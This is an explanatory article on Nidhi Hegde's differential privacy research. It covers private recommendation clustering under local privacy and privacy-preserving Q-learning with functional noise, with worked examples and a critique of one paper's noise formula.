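# Nidhi Hegde's Research on Differential Privacy in Machine Learning

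## Differential privacy and Hegde's work on it

Nidhi Hegde is a computer scientist at the University of Alberta in Edmonton and a fellow of the Alberta Machine Intelligence Institute (Amii). She works on privacy and fairness in machine learning. Her privacy papers concern differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much an algorithm's output can reveal about any one person whose data it used. The earliest, from 2012, covers grouping items such as films for recommendation when users do not disclose their true ratings. A 2019 paper addresses how to release a trained model without exposing its training data. Since 2021, she and her coauthors have mainly studied programs that repeatedly choose among options and learn from private feedback.

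Deleting the names from a dataset, long a common practice, doesn't always protect the people in it. In 2008, Arvind Narayanan and Vitaly Shmatikov showed that they could identify individual subscribers in the film ratings that Netflix had published without names for a prize competition. Chandak, Hu and Hegde (2023), in *Differentially Private Algorithms for Efficient Online Matroid Optimization*, cite this case as a reason for wanting stronger protection, since a person's ratings reveal what that person has watched. For that protection, most researchers now use differential privacy, which Cynthia Dwork and three colleagues introduced in 2006. Apple and official statisticians have also adopted it, as *Infinitely divisible privacy and beyond I* (2025) notes in a short history of the field.

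### The definition

Take an algorithm A that uses some randomness, and two datasets D and D′ that differ in one person's record. Researchers call such a pair neighbouring inputs. A is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every neighbouring pair and every set S of possible outputs,

Pr[A(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[A(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

D and D′ are interchangeable, so the inequality must hold in both directions. When δ = 0, an ε of 0.1 means that no output can be more than 1.105 times as likely on one dataset as on the other. The factor rises to 2.72 at ε = 1 and to 148 at ε = 5, which protects very little. At ε = 0 the output does not depend on the data, so privacy is perfect but the output is useless.

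ε limits how well an observer can guess from the output whether the dataset is D or D′. If the observer knows everything else about the dataset and thinks the two equally likely, the probability of guessing correctly is at most e^ε/(1 + e^ε). This is 73% at ε = 1 and 52.5% at ε = 0.1, compared with 50% for a coin toss. For small ε, Chandak (2023), in a master's thesis with the same title as the joint paper, approximates the observer's minimum probability of guessing wrong as 1/2 − ε/4.

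The δ sets how far an algorithm may exceed the bound. It should be far below 1/n for a dataset of n people, because an algorithm that published one randomly chosen person's complete record would satisfy the definition with δ = 1/n.

An adversary can still learn something useful about a user from a private output, although Chandak and colleagues write that this is impossible. If a private study finds that smoking causes cancer, an insurer learns something useful about every smoker, including those who took part. Differential privacy guarantees only that the insurer learns no more because a given smoker took part, beyond the small margin that ε allows.

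The other limit is that the protection a given ε provides depends on how a "record" is defined, meaning what neighbouring inputs may differ in. In Hegde's papers on repeated choice, the data are a sequence of rewards, and neighbouring sequences differ in a single round. This definition suits a clinic that sees each patient once. If a film viewer returns fifty times, each visit is protected at ε, but the bound for the whole viewing history weakens to 50ε. In her other work, the protected unit is one user's data or an entire reward function, so her values of ε cannot be compared directly across papers.

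### Noise, and how it adds up

Most private algorithms compute a quantity and add random noise to it. The amount of noise depends on the sensitivity, which is the most the quantity can change between neighbouring inputs. Suppose a hospital wants to publish how many of its patients have diabetes. Changing one patient's record moves the count by at most 1, so the sensitivity is 1.

The standard method draws the noise from a Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak at zero and falls off as e^(−|x|/b), where b is called the scale. Shifting this curve sideways by the sensitivity, Δ, changes its height at any point by a factor of at most e^(Δ/b). Setting b to Δ/ε makes that limit e^ε, the most the definition permits. For a count, which has a sensitivity of 1, the scale at ε = 0.1 is 10. About half of all draws then fall within 7 of zero, and one in twenty falls more than 30 away. Noise of this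 size makes little difference to a true count of 4,120, but it could turn a true count of 12 into −5.

The hospital may round −5 up to zero before publishing. This is post-processing, meaning further computation on a private output, and it leaves the guarantee intact as long as it does not use the raw data again. Noise distorts an average less than it distorts a small count. Chandak and colleagues add Laplace noise to the sum of an option's rewards, each between 0 and 1, and then divide by the number of rewards. With a thousand rewards at ε = 0.1, the noise in the average has a scale of only 0.01.

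Noise from a Gaussian distribution, the ordinary bell curve, is the main alternative. It cannot satisfy the definition with δ = 0, because its tails fall off too fast. Hu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Connecting Thompson Sampling and UCB*, state their guarantee in a version made for it, Gaussian differential privacy (GDP), which Jinshuo Dong and colleagues developed. An algorithm is η-GDP if telling D from D′ by its output is at least as hard as telling apart two bell curves of standard deviation 1 whose centres lie η apart. Adding Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to a quantity of sensitivity s gives η = s/σ. To get back to the familiar terms, for any chosen ε,

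δ = Φ(−ε/η + η/2) − e^ε · Φ(−ε/η − η/2),

where Φ(x) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below x. At ε = 1, an η of 1 gives δ ≈ 0.13, and an η of 0.5 gives δ ≈ 0.007. So even a modest-looking η can be a weak promise in the older currency.

Each further use of the same data loses more privacy, and composition rules give the total loss. In the simplest rule, basic composition, the ε's add. Ten counts from the same patients at ε = 0.1 each give a total of ε = 1, so a hospital that wants to stay at 0.1 overall must give each count ε = 0.01, with noise of scale 100. In Chandak and colleagues' work, the learner sees K rewards in every round, so each reward gets only ε/K. The total grows more slowly with Gaussian noise because the squares of the η's add. A hundred uses multiply η by 10, whereas basic composition would multiply ε by 100. This difference is large for an algorithm that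 uses its data thousands of times, which is why Hu and colleagues found GDP well suited to their analysis.

### Who adds the noise

The hospital in these examples holds everyone's raw records and adds noise only to what it publishes. This is the central model, which requires people to trust whoever holds the data. In the local model, each user adds noise to their data before sending it, so nobody else holds the true data.

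The oldest local method predates differential privacy by four decades. Stanley Warner proposed randomised response in 1965 for survey questions that people would rather not answer honestly. In its simplest form, each person gives the true yes-or-no answer with probability p and the opposite answer otherwise, using a coin or dial that the interviewer cannot see. For the method to be ε-differentially private, a "yes" from someone whose truth is yes may be at most e^ε times as likely as a "yes" from someone whose truth is no. That means p/(1 − p) = e^ε, or p = e^ε/(1 + e^ε). At ε = 1 this is 2.718/3.718, so a person tells the truth about 73% of the time. (It is the same 73% as in the guessing game, since the interviewer's best guess is simply to believe the answer.)

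No single answer proves anything, but the interviewer can still estimate the total. Suppose the true answer is yes for 300 of 1,000 people. On average, about 219 of them will report yes, as will about 188 of the other 700, or about 408 in total. The interviewer knows p, so they can subtract the 269 yeses expected if everyone's true answer were no, then divide by 2p − 1 = 0.462 to get roughly 300.

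The random flips make this estimate less accurate, adding an error with a standard deviation of about 30 people in a thousand. If a trusted party counted the true answers and added Laplace noise at the same ε = 1, the standard deviation would be 1.4. With a million respondents, the local error grows to about 960 people, which is a much smaller share of the total, while the central error stays at 1.4. Hegde's recommendation work uses the local model. Her papers on repeated choice let the learner see raw rewards and protect them only from somebody who watches the choices. This guarantee is weaker, but it reduces accuracy much less.

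### From networks to privacy

Hegde worked on networking before she turned to privacy. She earned her doctorate in computer science at the University of Missouri, and her papers from the 2000s, listed in the bibliography dblp under *Nidhi Hegde 0001*, deal mostly with the capacity of mobile and wireless networks. (The number distinguishes her from two other researchers of the same name, at IIT Kanpur and Google Research.) In Amii's profile *Meet Nidhi Hegde* (2024), she traces her interest in differential privacy to a film recommendation project with a company the profile does not name. The company may have been Technicolor, since her homepage lists privacy in recommendations among her subjects at its Paris research lab, and the dates are consistent.

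From 2015 to 2018, Hegde led a machine learning team at Bell Labs in France, where her new work was mostly not on privacy. Privacy became her main focus at Borealis AI, the research institute of the Royal Bank of Canada. According to her faculty page, her team there worked on privacy-preserving methods for machine learning models, along with other applications for the bank. She joined the University of Alberta in February 2020. CIFAR, a Canadian research organisation, appointed her a Canada CIFAR AI Chair in 2021.

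Hegde did the recommendation work with Siddhartha Banerjee and Laurent Massoulié. They presented it at a conference in 2012 and published a journal version in 2015. Massoulié collaborated with her regularly in those years, on subjects as different as home energy storage and social networks. Banerjee's joint papers with her in dblp are all versions of this one.

Baoxiang Wang was a doctoral student at the Chinese University of Hong Kong when Wang and Hegde (2019) wrote *Privacy-preserving Q-Learning with Functional Noise in Continuous Spaces*, which lists Borealis AI in Edmonton as an affiliation for both. Wang spent 16 months of the doctorate visiting the University of Alberta and the Royal Bank of Canada, according to CUHK-Shenzhen's profile. The Vector Institute's page on Wang lists Siu On Chan and Andrej Bogdanov as the doctoral advisers, so Wang was a visiting collaborator and not Hegde's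 student.

Bingshan Hu has written more privacy papers with Hegde than anyone else has. Hu's doctoral thesis at the University of Victoria, *Bandit Algorithms with Graphical Feedback Models and Privacy Awareness*, was supervised by Nishant Mehta and was partly about private algorithms for repeated choice. Before finishing it, Hu wrote a first paper with Hegde, *Near-Optimal Algorithms for Differentially Private Online Learning in a Stochastic Environment* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2021), together with Mehta and Zhiming Huang, who was also at Victoria. According to Hu's homepage, Hegde at Alberta and Mark Schmidt and Mathias Lécuyer at the University of British Columbia jointly hosted Hu as a postdoctoral researcher from November 2021 to October 2023. In 2022, Hu and Hegde wrote a paper without other co-authors on private Thompson Sampling, a randomised way of choosing between options.

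Kushagra Chandak joined them for the 2023 paper as a master's student at Alberta. Chandak thanks Hegde and Hu for the chance to work on the project, and credits Hu with suggesting how to break the problem into simpler ones and with the ideas for two of the proofs. Chandak also credits Csaba Szepesvári, another Alberta researcher, with three proofs for the thesis. The newest joint privacy paper on Hu's list is from 2025. Huang returned for that paper, and the new collaborators were Lécuyer and Tianyue Zhang, of the Université de Montréal and the Mila institute.

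### Privacy beside fairness

Hegde describes her recent research as work on robust and trustworthy machine learning, the study of whether models are safe to rely on as well as accurate. She includes privacy, fairness and robustness in this field. When the University of Alberta (2020) introduced her as a new professor, she said her goal was algorithms that are "private and fair by design". She explained both terms in the University of Alberta's *Innovator Spotlight* (2023). A trained model is private if, among other things, nobody can infer from it that a certain person's data helped to train it, which is close to what differential privacy formalises. It is fair if its outcomes are similar across groups, such as when it is no more accurate for a majority than for a minority.

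Her fairness papers are a separate line of research. In 2022, Liam Peet-Pare, Hegde and Alona Fyshe wrote one on long-term fairness for minority groups. It draws on performative prediction, the study of models whose predictions change the population they describe. For example, a lender's refusals affect who can repay later. It also draws on distributionally robust optimisation, which trains a model for the worst case among many plausible populations rather than the average one. In 2023, Akash Saravanan, Dhruv Mullick, Habibur Rahman and Hegde presented FineDeb, a framework for reducing bias in language models.

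Davidson (2021), announcing Hegde's chair for CIFAR, reports that Hegde is interested in whether privacy is "a hindrance or an advantage" for classifiers that assure fairness. Privacy could hinder fairness because noise of scale 10 barely changes a figure for 10,000 people but can swamp one for 20, so an algorithm that treats every record alike may still serve a small group worse. It might also help, since a model that cannot rely heavily on any single record is less able to memorise the quirks of its training data. Hegde does not seem to have published an answer. None of the titles that dblp lists for her up to June 2024 combines the two subjects, and neither do her later papers with Hu.

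In the same announcement, Davidson writes that differential privacy works well for many applications but less well in health care, where the personal details may be what matters, and that Hegde was looking into new definitions of privacy for such cases. The papers since then have kept the standard definition, even the one by Hu and colleagues, whose motivating example is a hospital running clinical trials.

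### Privacy as an objective

People who design private algorithms usually try to maximize accuracy within the limits that privacy imposes. Xi He, a privacy researcher at the University of Waterloo, describes this approach in the Vector Institute's *How Vector Researcher Xi He uses differential privacy* as "maximum utility, subject to privacy requirements". In the systems Xi He builds, the analyst instead states how much error is tolerable, say plus or minus 10, and the system looks for the method that achieves it with the least privacy loss. For a simple count with Laplace noise, staying within 10 of the truth 95% of the time takes an ε of about 0.3. The relationship between error and ε is the same in both approaches, but these systems fix the error and solve for ε.

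In 2024, Hegde told Amii, "Maybe you should think of privacy as an objective itself." She said the aim would then be to satisfy both privacy and accuracy, rather than to give up accuracy for privacy.

The remark leaves open what this would change in practice. Noise would still reduce accuracy, since the scale of the noise on a count is 1/ε however the goal is described. A more promising reading is that researchers should consider privacy while designing an algorithm, instead of adding noise to a finished one. The 2025 paper partly does this, because Hu and colleagues start from a method that already makes random choices and ask how much privacy that randomness can provide. Yet their title still refers to "trade-offs between privacy and regret", where regret is the reward lost through imperfect choices, and Hegde's first paper on the subject was called *The Price of Privacy in Untrusted Recommendation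 Engines*.

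## Grouping items for recommendation when users keep their ratings private

In October 2006, Netflix released 100,480,507 film ratings from 480,189 subscribers for its prize competition. Narayanan and Shmatikov (2008), in *Robust De-anonymization of Large Datasets*, measured how much a stranger would have to know about a subscriber to identify that person's record. Eight ratings and their dates were enough for 99% of records, even if two of the ratings were wrong and the dates were up to two weeks off. For 68% of records, two ratings with dates accurate to three days were enough. They then used public ratings on the Internet Movie Database to find the Netflix records of known people, along with their apparent political preferences.

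The attack works because film ratings are sparse. Each person has rated a small part of the catalogue, and hardly any two people have rated the same part. Sparsity is also why it is so hard to learn from people who hide their ratings.

*The Price of Privacy in Untrusted Recommendation Engines* (Banerjee, Hegde and Massoulié, 2012) takes the Netflix case as a reason not to trust the recommender with ratings at all. Its scheme uses the local model of privacy, in which users keep their ratings on their own devices and send only a noisy answer to a question. The recommender uses the answers to sort the films into clusters, which it publishes. Someone who liked three films in a cluster can then look up the others without telling anybody. Publishing the clusters does not weaken the privacy guarantee, because it is post-processing of the noisy answers.

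### The model

Each of N items belongs to one of L hidden clusters, and each of U users belongs to one of K hidden groups. Each user has rated w items, drawn uniformly at random, as "like" or "dislike". A user in group k likes an item in cluster ℓ with probability b_kℓ. The recommender succeeds only if it puts every item in the right cluster, and the sample complexity is the number of users it needs to do so.

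The privacy guarantee covers all of a user's data, including which items they have rated. Any given answer must therefore be almost as likely to come from someone who has seen a film as from someone who hasn't.

Under ε-local privacy, one answer carries at most 1.44ε bits of information about the user's data. Sorting N items into two clusters takes N bits, so the recommender needs at least N/(1.44ε) users. For 10,000 films at ε = 1, it needs at least about 6,900 users.

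### When users have rated much of the catalogue

If w is a constant fraction of N, such as a third of all films, Banerjee and colleagues' Pairwise-Preference algorithm comes close to this bound. It has four steps:

1. The recommender sends each user two items picked at random.
2. The user computes one bit, which is 1 if they have rated both items and rated them the same way, and 0 otherwise. (This is the version in the proof. The paper's main text sets the bit to 1 only if the user liked both.)
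3. The user sends the bit through randomised response, so at ε = 1 they report it truthfully 73% of the time.
4. The recommender adds up the reports for each pair in an N × N matrix and applies spectral clustering.

Spectral clustering works because two items in the same cluster tend to agree with the same other items, so their rows in the matrix follow the same pattern. This pattern is hard to see by comparing rows directly, because the matrix is nearly empty. With 10,000 films and 92,000 users, the recommender asks about only one pair of films in 540. The matrix's top L eigenvectors capture the patterns that many rows share. They give each item L coordinates, and the standard k-means method then groups items whose coordinates are close together.

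Up to a constant factor, N log N users are enough, provided that the clusters can be told apart in the eigenvectors. With the natural logarithm and a constant of 1, that is about 92,000 users for 10,000 films. The paper's introduction gives the figure as N log N/ε, but the theorem treats ε as fixed.

### When users have rated very little of it

If each user has rated only 10 of the 10,000 films, the chance that a user has rated both films in a random pair is about one in 1.1 million. Almost every true bit is therefore 0, but the noise makes 27% of users whose true bit is 0 report a 1. Banerjee and colleagues estimate that Pairwise-Preference would need N²/w² times as many users as before, or 92 billion in this example. Even that is probably too low, because it accounts for the shortage of users who have rated both films but not for the false reports from everyone else.

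If users are willing to reveal which films they have rated and hide only whether they liked them, the recommender can ask each user about two films they have rated, and order N log N users are again enough. So the extra users are needed only when people also hide which films they have watched. That protection is hard to give up after the Netflix case, in which an attacker could have learned a person's full viewing history.

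For users who hide both, the paper's main algorithm is MaxSense, which asks about many films at once:

1. For each user, the recommender draws up a public list, including each item with probability θ/w, where θ is a constant such as 1.
2. The user computes one bit, which is 1 if they liked at least one item on the list, and 0 otherwise.
3. The user sends the bit through randomised response.
4. Each item's score is the number of users who reported a 1 when the item was on their list. The recommender groups items with similar scores, again using k-means.

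With θ = 1 and w = 10, a list has about 1,000 films, and the average user has rated one of them. The true bit is therefore often 1, but a 1 doesn't show which film caused it. A given film affects the answer only if the user has rated it, which happens one time in a thousand. The recommender needs a great many users to distinguish such a small effect from the noise.

Banerjee and colleagues put the number of users needed at order N² log N/(wε). In the example, this is about 92 million users, a thousand times as many as when users have rated a constant fraction of the films. If everyone agreed about every film and shared their ten ratings without any privacy, about 9,200 users would be enough to cover every film.

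The 1/ε in this formula understates the number of users needed for strong privacy. In the theorem for MaxSense, that number grows roughly as 1/ε² when ε is small, so going from ε = 1 to ε = 0.1 multiplies it by nearly 100. The paper offers a variant, Multi-MaxSense, to reduce this to 1/ε by splitting ε over several questions to each user. But the number of questions is ε rounded up, so at ε = 1 or below each user gets only one question and the variant gives no improvement.

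### Why a better question would not help much

Banerjee and colleagues show that other fixed questions can do little better than MaxSense. The reason is easiest to see in a case without privacy, where each user has rated a single film, everyone agrees which films are good, and each user may send only one bit.

Any yes-or-no question then amounts to asking whether the user's film-and-rating pair is on a given list. If the list has one pair, such as "film 4,812, liked", a yes is very informative, but only one user in 20,000 can give it. If it has half the pairs, half the users say yes, but each yes could refer to any of 10,000 pairs. The paper proves that, for any list, one answer carries at most about 1/N of a bit about the clusters, so learning all N labels takes on the order of N² users, or 100 million.

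The limit applies to each user separately. If it were one bit per user on average, each user could report their film and rating in full with probability 1/log N and otherwise send nothing. On the order of N log² N users, or roughly a million, would then be enough. Local privacy rules this out because every answer must meet the ε bound.

For private answers and larger w, the proof uses two hypothetical people drawn independently from everyone who might have given the same answer. If the two never have a rated film in common, the answer carries no information about the clusters. Privacy keeps their overlap close to chance because an answer can make any particular set of ratings at most e^ε times as likely as before. Two people with 10 random films each out of 10,000 share a film about 1% of the time. An answer therefore carries at most order w²/N bits, and the recommender needs at least order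 N²/w² users, or a million in the example.

A finer argument limits how far one answer can shift the odds for all the films together. It raises the minimum to order N²/w, or 10 million, which MaxSense matches up to the factor log N. But this argument requires ε below 0.69 and w far below the cube root of N, which is 21.5 for 10,000 films. The example has ε = 1 and w = 10, which don't meet these conditions, so the paper proves only the weaker bound for it.

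### What the result depends on

These figures are growth rates that leave out constants, which can be large, so they shouldn't be read as forecasts. In an easy case for MaxSense, all users agree, half the films are good, and N, w, ε and θ are as above. When a film is on the list, the share of users reporting a 1 is only about 0.026 percentage points higher if the film is good than if it is bad. Labelling all 10,000 films correctly would then take close to 4 billion users by a normal approximation, compared with 92 million by the formula. Accepting 5% wrong labels would cut this to about 700 million. The paper also extends its results to allow some errors, so the problem is hard even when a perfect clustering isn't required.

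A more serious limitation is that MaxSense gives each film only one number, which roughly measures its popularity. Suppose half the users like 90% of comedies and 10% of horror films, and the other half have the opposite taste. If there are as many comedies as horror films, every film has 50% approval. MaxSense then gives comedies and horror films the same expected score and cannot separate them, however many users there are. Pairwise-Preference could separate them, given enough ratings per user, because a user rates two comedies the same way 82% of the time but a comedy and a horror film the same way only 18% of the time. Banerjee and colleagues exclude exact ties by assumption, but near ties still require many users, because the number needed grows as the inverse square of the gap between clusters. They leave open whether an algorithm could be as efficient without such a strong condition.

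Finding shared tastes of this kind is much of the point of recommending from other people's ratings. If the catalogue were small, I would therefore worry more about the separation condition than about the number of users.

The model also assumes that people rate a random selection of films, whereas real viewers favor popular ones. A recommender would learn about popular films sooner and need even more users to learn about obscure ones. Each user answers only once, and every further round of questions would add to the privacy loss.

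### Adaptive questions

The lower bounds so far apply when the recommender fixes its questions in advance. It could instead choose each question based on earlier answers, for example by no longer asking about films it has already grouped. For this case, Banerjee and colleagues prove only that order N log N users are necessary, and only for w = 1. They leave open whether the true number is N².

*Local Privacy, Data Processing Inequalities, and Minimax Rates* (Duchi, Jordan and Wainwright, 2013), from about the same time, seems to settle that question. Suppose there are two possible states of the world, and d is the total variation distance between them, which is the largest difference in the probability of any event in one user's data. The paper shows that for small ε, n private answers carry at most order ε²nd² of information for telling the two states apart, even if each question depends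 on earlier answers.

Suppose two ways of clustering the films differ for only one film. When w = 1, a user's data can differ between them only if the user rated that film, so d = 1/N. The recommender therefore needs on the order of N²/ε² users to place even that one film reliably, even if it asks adaptive questions. Neither paper draws this conclusion, but it follows from the inequality. For larger w, d = w/N and the same argument gives N²/(w²ε²), so adaptive questions might still reduce the number of users needed by a factor of up to w.

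### Later work

A later result on a more general problem gives the same growth rate. In *Locally Differentially Private Sparse Vector Aggregation*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2021) study how a server can estimate the frequency of each of d possible items when each user holds at most k of them. They prove that the best achievable error with n users is about (1/ε)·√(k log d/n), up to logarithmic factors. In the film problem, k is w and d is N, and the clusters differ by about w/N in how often users have seen and liked a film. Getting the error below w/N takes on the order of N² log N/(wε²) users, which matches the MaxSense figure once the 1/ε² factor from its theorem is included. Their lower bound is for estimating frequencies, so it supports the optimality of MaxSense but does not prove it for clustering.

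Zhou and colleagues also show that the factor √k drops out of the error under a weaker guarantee, where ε protects only one item at a time rather than a user's whole list. By the same calculation, the example would then need about 9 million users instead of 92 million.

Zhao, Yue and colleagues (2026) describe a method much like MaxSense in *Robust Estimation of Sparse Numerical Vectors under Local Differential Privacy*. In both methods, the server sends each user a random list of items. The user adds up their values for those items, whereas MaxSense takes the maximum. The user then clips the total to a narrow range and adds noise, and a correction removes the bias from clipping. The error shrinks with the number of users at the same rate as in the best earlier methods, so the N²/w scaling remains.

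They are mainly concerned with fake users, whom Banerjee and colleagues do not consider. Local privacy makes honest answers depend only weakly on the data, so a few dishonest ones can outweigh them. In the easy case above, suppose fake accounts make up about one in 3,400 users and report a 1 whenever a certain bad film is on their list and a 0 otherwise. They would lift that film's score to the level of the good films. Clipping limits each fake account's influence, and Zhao and colleagues prove a bound on the total damage that holds for any attack strategy.

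Real catalogues mostly fall into the case that requires more users, where each user has rated only a small fraction of the items. The MovieLens 32M dataset, used for the experiments in *Communication-Efficient Publication of Sparse Vectors under Differential Privacy* (2025), has 32 million ratings of 87,585 films by 200,948 users. The average user has rated about 159 films, or 0.18% of the total. By the MaxSense formula, a catalogue of that size would need about 550 million users at ε = 1, even before constant factors are included.

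Practical systems work with far fewer users, but their privacy guarantees are usually weaker. Parsarad and Wagner (2025), in *Privacy-Utility-Bias Trade-offs for Privacy-Preserving Recommender Systems*, tested four recommenders on film ratings from about 6,000 users and business reviews from about 10,000. Their local method adds noise to each item separately, so its ε does not cover a user's whole history as it does in MaxSense. Relaxing privacy improved how well the recommenders ranked popular items, but they ranked unpopular items poorly at every ε. Users with niche tastes consistently got the worst recommendations.

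## Releasing a trained model without exposing its training data

The recommender in the film scheme never sees anyone's true ratings. Wang and Hegde instead work in the central model of differential privacy, where the trainer sees the raw data, so the noise has to keep the published model from revealing its training data.

The model is a value function, which a program learns by trying actions and receiving numerical rewards, and those rewards are the data to protect. Two reward functions are neighbouring if they differ by at most 1 for every action in every state. Someone who sees the published value function should barely be able to tell which of the two trained it.

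### Q-learning and how to reverse it

In its account of this work, RBC Borealis (formerly Borealis AI) gives the example of a program that chooses drugs for a patient. The patient's symptoms are the state, each drug is an action, and the reward depends on whether the symptoms improve. The value Q(s, a) estimates the total reward from taking action a in state s and choosing well from then on. Each step of delay multiplies a reward by a discount factor γ, such as 0.9.

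Q-learning corrects these estimates after every action. Suppose Q(s, a) is 9, the program takes action a and receives a reward of 2.8, and the best value available in the next state is 8. The total should have been about 2.8 + 0.9 × 8 = 10, so the program moves its estimate from 9 towards 10. In deep Q-learning, a neural network computes the values, and each correction adjusts the network's weights.

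Once the estimates have settled, anyone who knows how actions lead to new states can calculate the reward by subtracting the discounted best value at the next state from the published value. With a discount factor of 0.9, a published value of 10 followed by a best value of 8 gives a reward of 10 − 0.9 × 8 = 2.8.

An observer who sees only the program's choices can try inverse reinforcement learning, which searches for a reward function that would make those choices the best. Many reward functions fit, since doubling every reward leaves the best choices unchanged, so the method needs a rule for picking one. Prakash, Paruchuri and colleagues (2021), in *How Private Is Your RL Policy?*, pick the one whose rewards have the smallest total size. Wang and Hegde cite this kind of attack as their reason for protecting rewards, which can reflect people's preferences.

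### Why the usual methods fall short

The obvious defence is to add separate noise to the value of each state. Gaussian noise is scaled to the sensitivity, measured as the square root of the sum of the squared changes, which is √n if each of n values can change by 1. A hundred states therefore need 10 times as much noise as one, and a million need 1,000 times as much. A continuous space, where the state might be a temperature or a dose, has infinitely many states, so the noise grows without limit.

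An earlier method by Borja Balle, Maziar Gomrokchi and Doina Precup avoids this by working from a fixed set of recorded experiences. Wang and Hegde say its guarantee fails when someone asks for the value of a new state. However, it protects more in one respect, because its neighbouring datasets may differ in states and actions as well as rewards, according to the NeurIPS (2019) summary of the paper's reviews.

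The standard way to train a neural network privately is to add noise to its gradients, which determine how training adjusts its weights. The trainer computes a gradient for each record in a batch, shortens any that exceed a fixed length, and adds noise to their average. If two datasets differ in only one record, the average over a batch of 64 can change by only about a sixty-fourth of that length, so a little noise is enough to hide the difference. But two neighbouring reward functions may differ in every reward, so all 64 gradients can change and the noise has to be about 64 times larger.

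### A random function as noise

In *Differential Privacy for Functions and Functional Data*, Hall, Rinaldo and Wasserman (2012) showed how to protect a whole function by adding a random function drawn from a Gaussian process. A Gaussian process is a distribution over functions in which the values at any set of points follow a joint bell curve. A formula called the kernel sets how strongly the values at two points are correlated.

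Wang and Hegde treat the state as a number between 0 and 1 and use the kernel exp(−β|x − y|). At β = 10, the noise at states 0.01 apart has a correlation of about 0.90. The correlation drops to 0.37 at a distance of 0.1 and to below 0.01 at 0.5. Because the noise at neighbouring states is nearly the same, an observer gains little by asking about many of them and averaging the answers.

Nobody can store a random function at infinitely many points, so the algorithm draws its values as it needs them:

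1. At each new state, the program draws a noise value for every action. It makes the draw consistent with the values it has already drawn at other states.
2. It takes the action for which the network's value plus the noise is highest, then observes the reward and the next state.
3. It computes the Q-learning correction from the noisy values of both states.
4. After a batch of B steps, it averages the corrections and updates the network once.
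5. At regular intervals, J times over the whole of training, it discards the noise function and starts a new one.

As an example of a consistent draw, suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 1 and the program drew 1.2 at state 0.40, the only state it has visited. If it now reaches 0.41, it draws from a bell curve with mean 1.09 and standard deviation 0.43. If it returns to 0.40, it uses 1.2 again. With this kernel, only the nearest visited state on each side affects a new draw, so the program keeps its list of states in order.

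### The guarantee

Let α be the learning rate, which sets the size of each update, and T the number of steps, so that the program makes T/B updates. L limits how steeply the network's output can change from state to state, and k is a number chosen in advance to limit how large the noise can get. Write x for 4α(k + 1)/B. The theorem sets β = 1/x and requires noise of standard deviation

σ ≥ √(2(T/B) ln(e + ε/δ)) · C/ε, where C = L²(x² + x).

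If 2k is also larger than 8.68√β·σ, the algorithm is differentially private at ε, with δ increased by J·exp(−(2k − 8.68√β·σ)²/2).

Wang and Hegde first have to show that the mechanism applies to neural networks. Hall and colleagues measure sensitivity with a norm that depends on both a function's height and its slope, so the mechanism requires functions for which that norm is finite. For this kernel, these include every function whose squared slope has a finite integral. Wang and Hegde show that finite neural networks meet this condition, including those built from ReLU, sigmoid and tanh units.

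The noise also feeds back into training, where a very large value could cause a very large update. Wang and Hegde therefore limit the highest point of the entire noise function, which works much better than limiting its value at each visited state and adding up the risks. Each new noise function could exceed the limit, so the addition to δ is proportional to J. Composition adds up the privacy loss over all the updates, and the required noise grows with the square root of the number of updates.

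The noise formula appears to be missing a square root. The proof considers two value functions, Q and Q′, which start out equal and receive one update each from neighbouring reward functions. It bounds the *square* of the norm of their difference:

‖Q − Q′‖² ≤ (1 + β/2)(xL)² + L²/(2β) = L²(x² + x) = C.

The sensitivity is the norm itself, so it is at most √C. *Noise-Aware Differentially Private Regression via Meta-Learning* (2024) also states Hall and colleagues' mechanism with noise proportional to the unsquared norm. When C is below 1, √C is larger than C, so the formula gives too little noise. For example, with α = 0.001, B = 64, k = 23 and L = 1, C is 0.0015 but √C is 0.039, 26 times as large.

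The same formula appears in the conference paper and in the preprint, *Privacy-preserving Q-Learning with Functional Noise in Continuous State Spaces* (2019), which Wang and Hegde last revised in November 2019. In the preprint's worked example, σ is about 0.31. With the square root, it would be about 3.7, so the published setting allows roughly 12 times the intended privacy loss per update.

That example also violates the condition on k, since 2k is 46 and the theorem requires more than about 128. This is probably harmless, because 46 is almost 150 standard deviations when σ is 0.31. The noise would essentially never reach it, so a sharper bound on the noise should fix the argument. The missing root is more serious because it changes how much noise a user of the method would add.

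Another problem with the pseudocode is that its last line returns the trained network without the noise function. Hall and colleagues' guarantee covers the sum of the two. Wang and Hegde evidently meant to include the noise, since the preprint refers elsewhere to releasing the "noised value function", and RBC Borealis also describes adding noise to the released function. But anyone who followed the pseudocode literally and published the network's weights would release something the guarantee doesn't cover. It would be safer to train a second network on the noisy values alone and publish that one, since that is only post-processing.

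### What the guarantee hides

The strength of this protection depends on the scale of the rewards. RBC Borealis gives the example of using a thumbs-up on social media as a reward. If a thumbs-up is worth 1 and its absence 0, all possible reward functions are neighbours, even two that represent opposite tastes. Ignoring δ, an observer at ε = 0.1 could distinguish those two only a little better than by guessing. The published function would then be almost useless for recommending anything, because a function that recommended well would reveal which taste it was trained on.

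The guarantee makes more sense when the reward is a total over many people, such as the number of users who liked a recommended film. Removing one user changes that number by at most 1 for any film, so the ε guarantee covers everything that user liked. The published function can still reflect the tastes of thousands of others.

The guarantee protects nothing else about the user. Wang and Hegde leave out states and actions, although they note that the states a program visits can include details such as age or occupation. Later work has mostly protected a person's whole trajectory, meaning the sequence of states, actions and rewards from one interaction. *Differentially Private Deep Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Rio, Barlier and colleagues, 2024) does this for continuous control tasks, using data collected in advance.

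In *Towards Differentially Private Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation*, He and Zhou (2026) apply differential privacy to a program that learns while it serves users. Their guarantee excludes the actions shown to the protected user, because a personalized service must let those actions depend on that user. With K users, the part of the regret due to privacy grows as K^(3/5), so it increases about 8 times when the number of users increases 32 times. Without privacy, regret grows as √K, or about 5.7 times for the same increase in users.

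### Experiments and attacks

Wang and Hegde report that their algorithm outperformed existing approaches in experiments. One reviewer welcomed these comparisons but noted that some of the methods were not directly comparable (NeurIPS, 2019). The proof that the algorithm finds nearly optimal values applies only when the number of states is finite. Another reviewer explained that no such proof existed for continuous states, even without privacy.

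Prakash and colleagues independently tested the functional-noise algorithm alongside seven other private methods. They used 24 versions of FrozenLake, a game in which the program crosses a small grid while avoiding holes. They tested eight values of ε from 0.1 to 10, plus a setting with no privacy, and repeated each run ten times. The functional-noise algorithm earned much lower returns than the others. However, its advantage lies in continuous spaces, which a grid of 25 or 100 squares does not test well.

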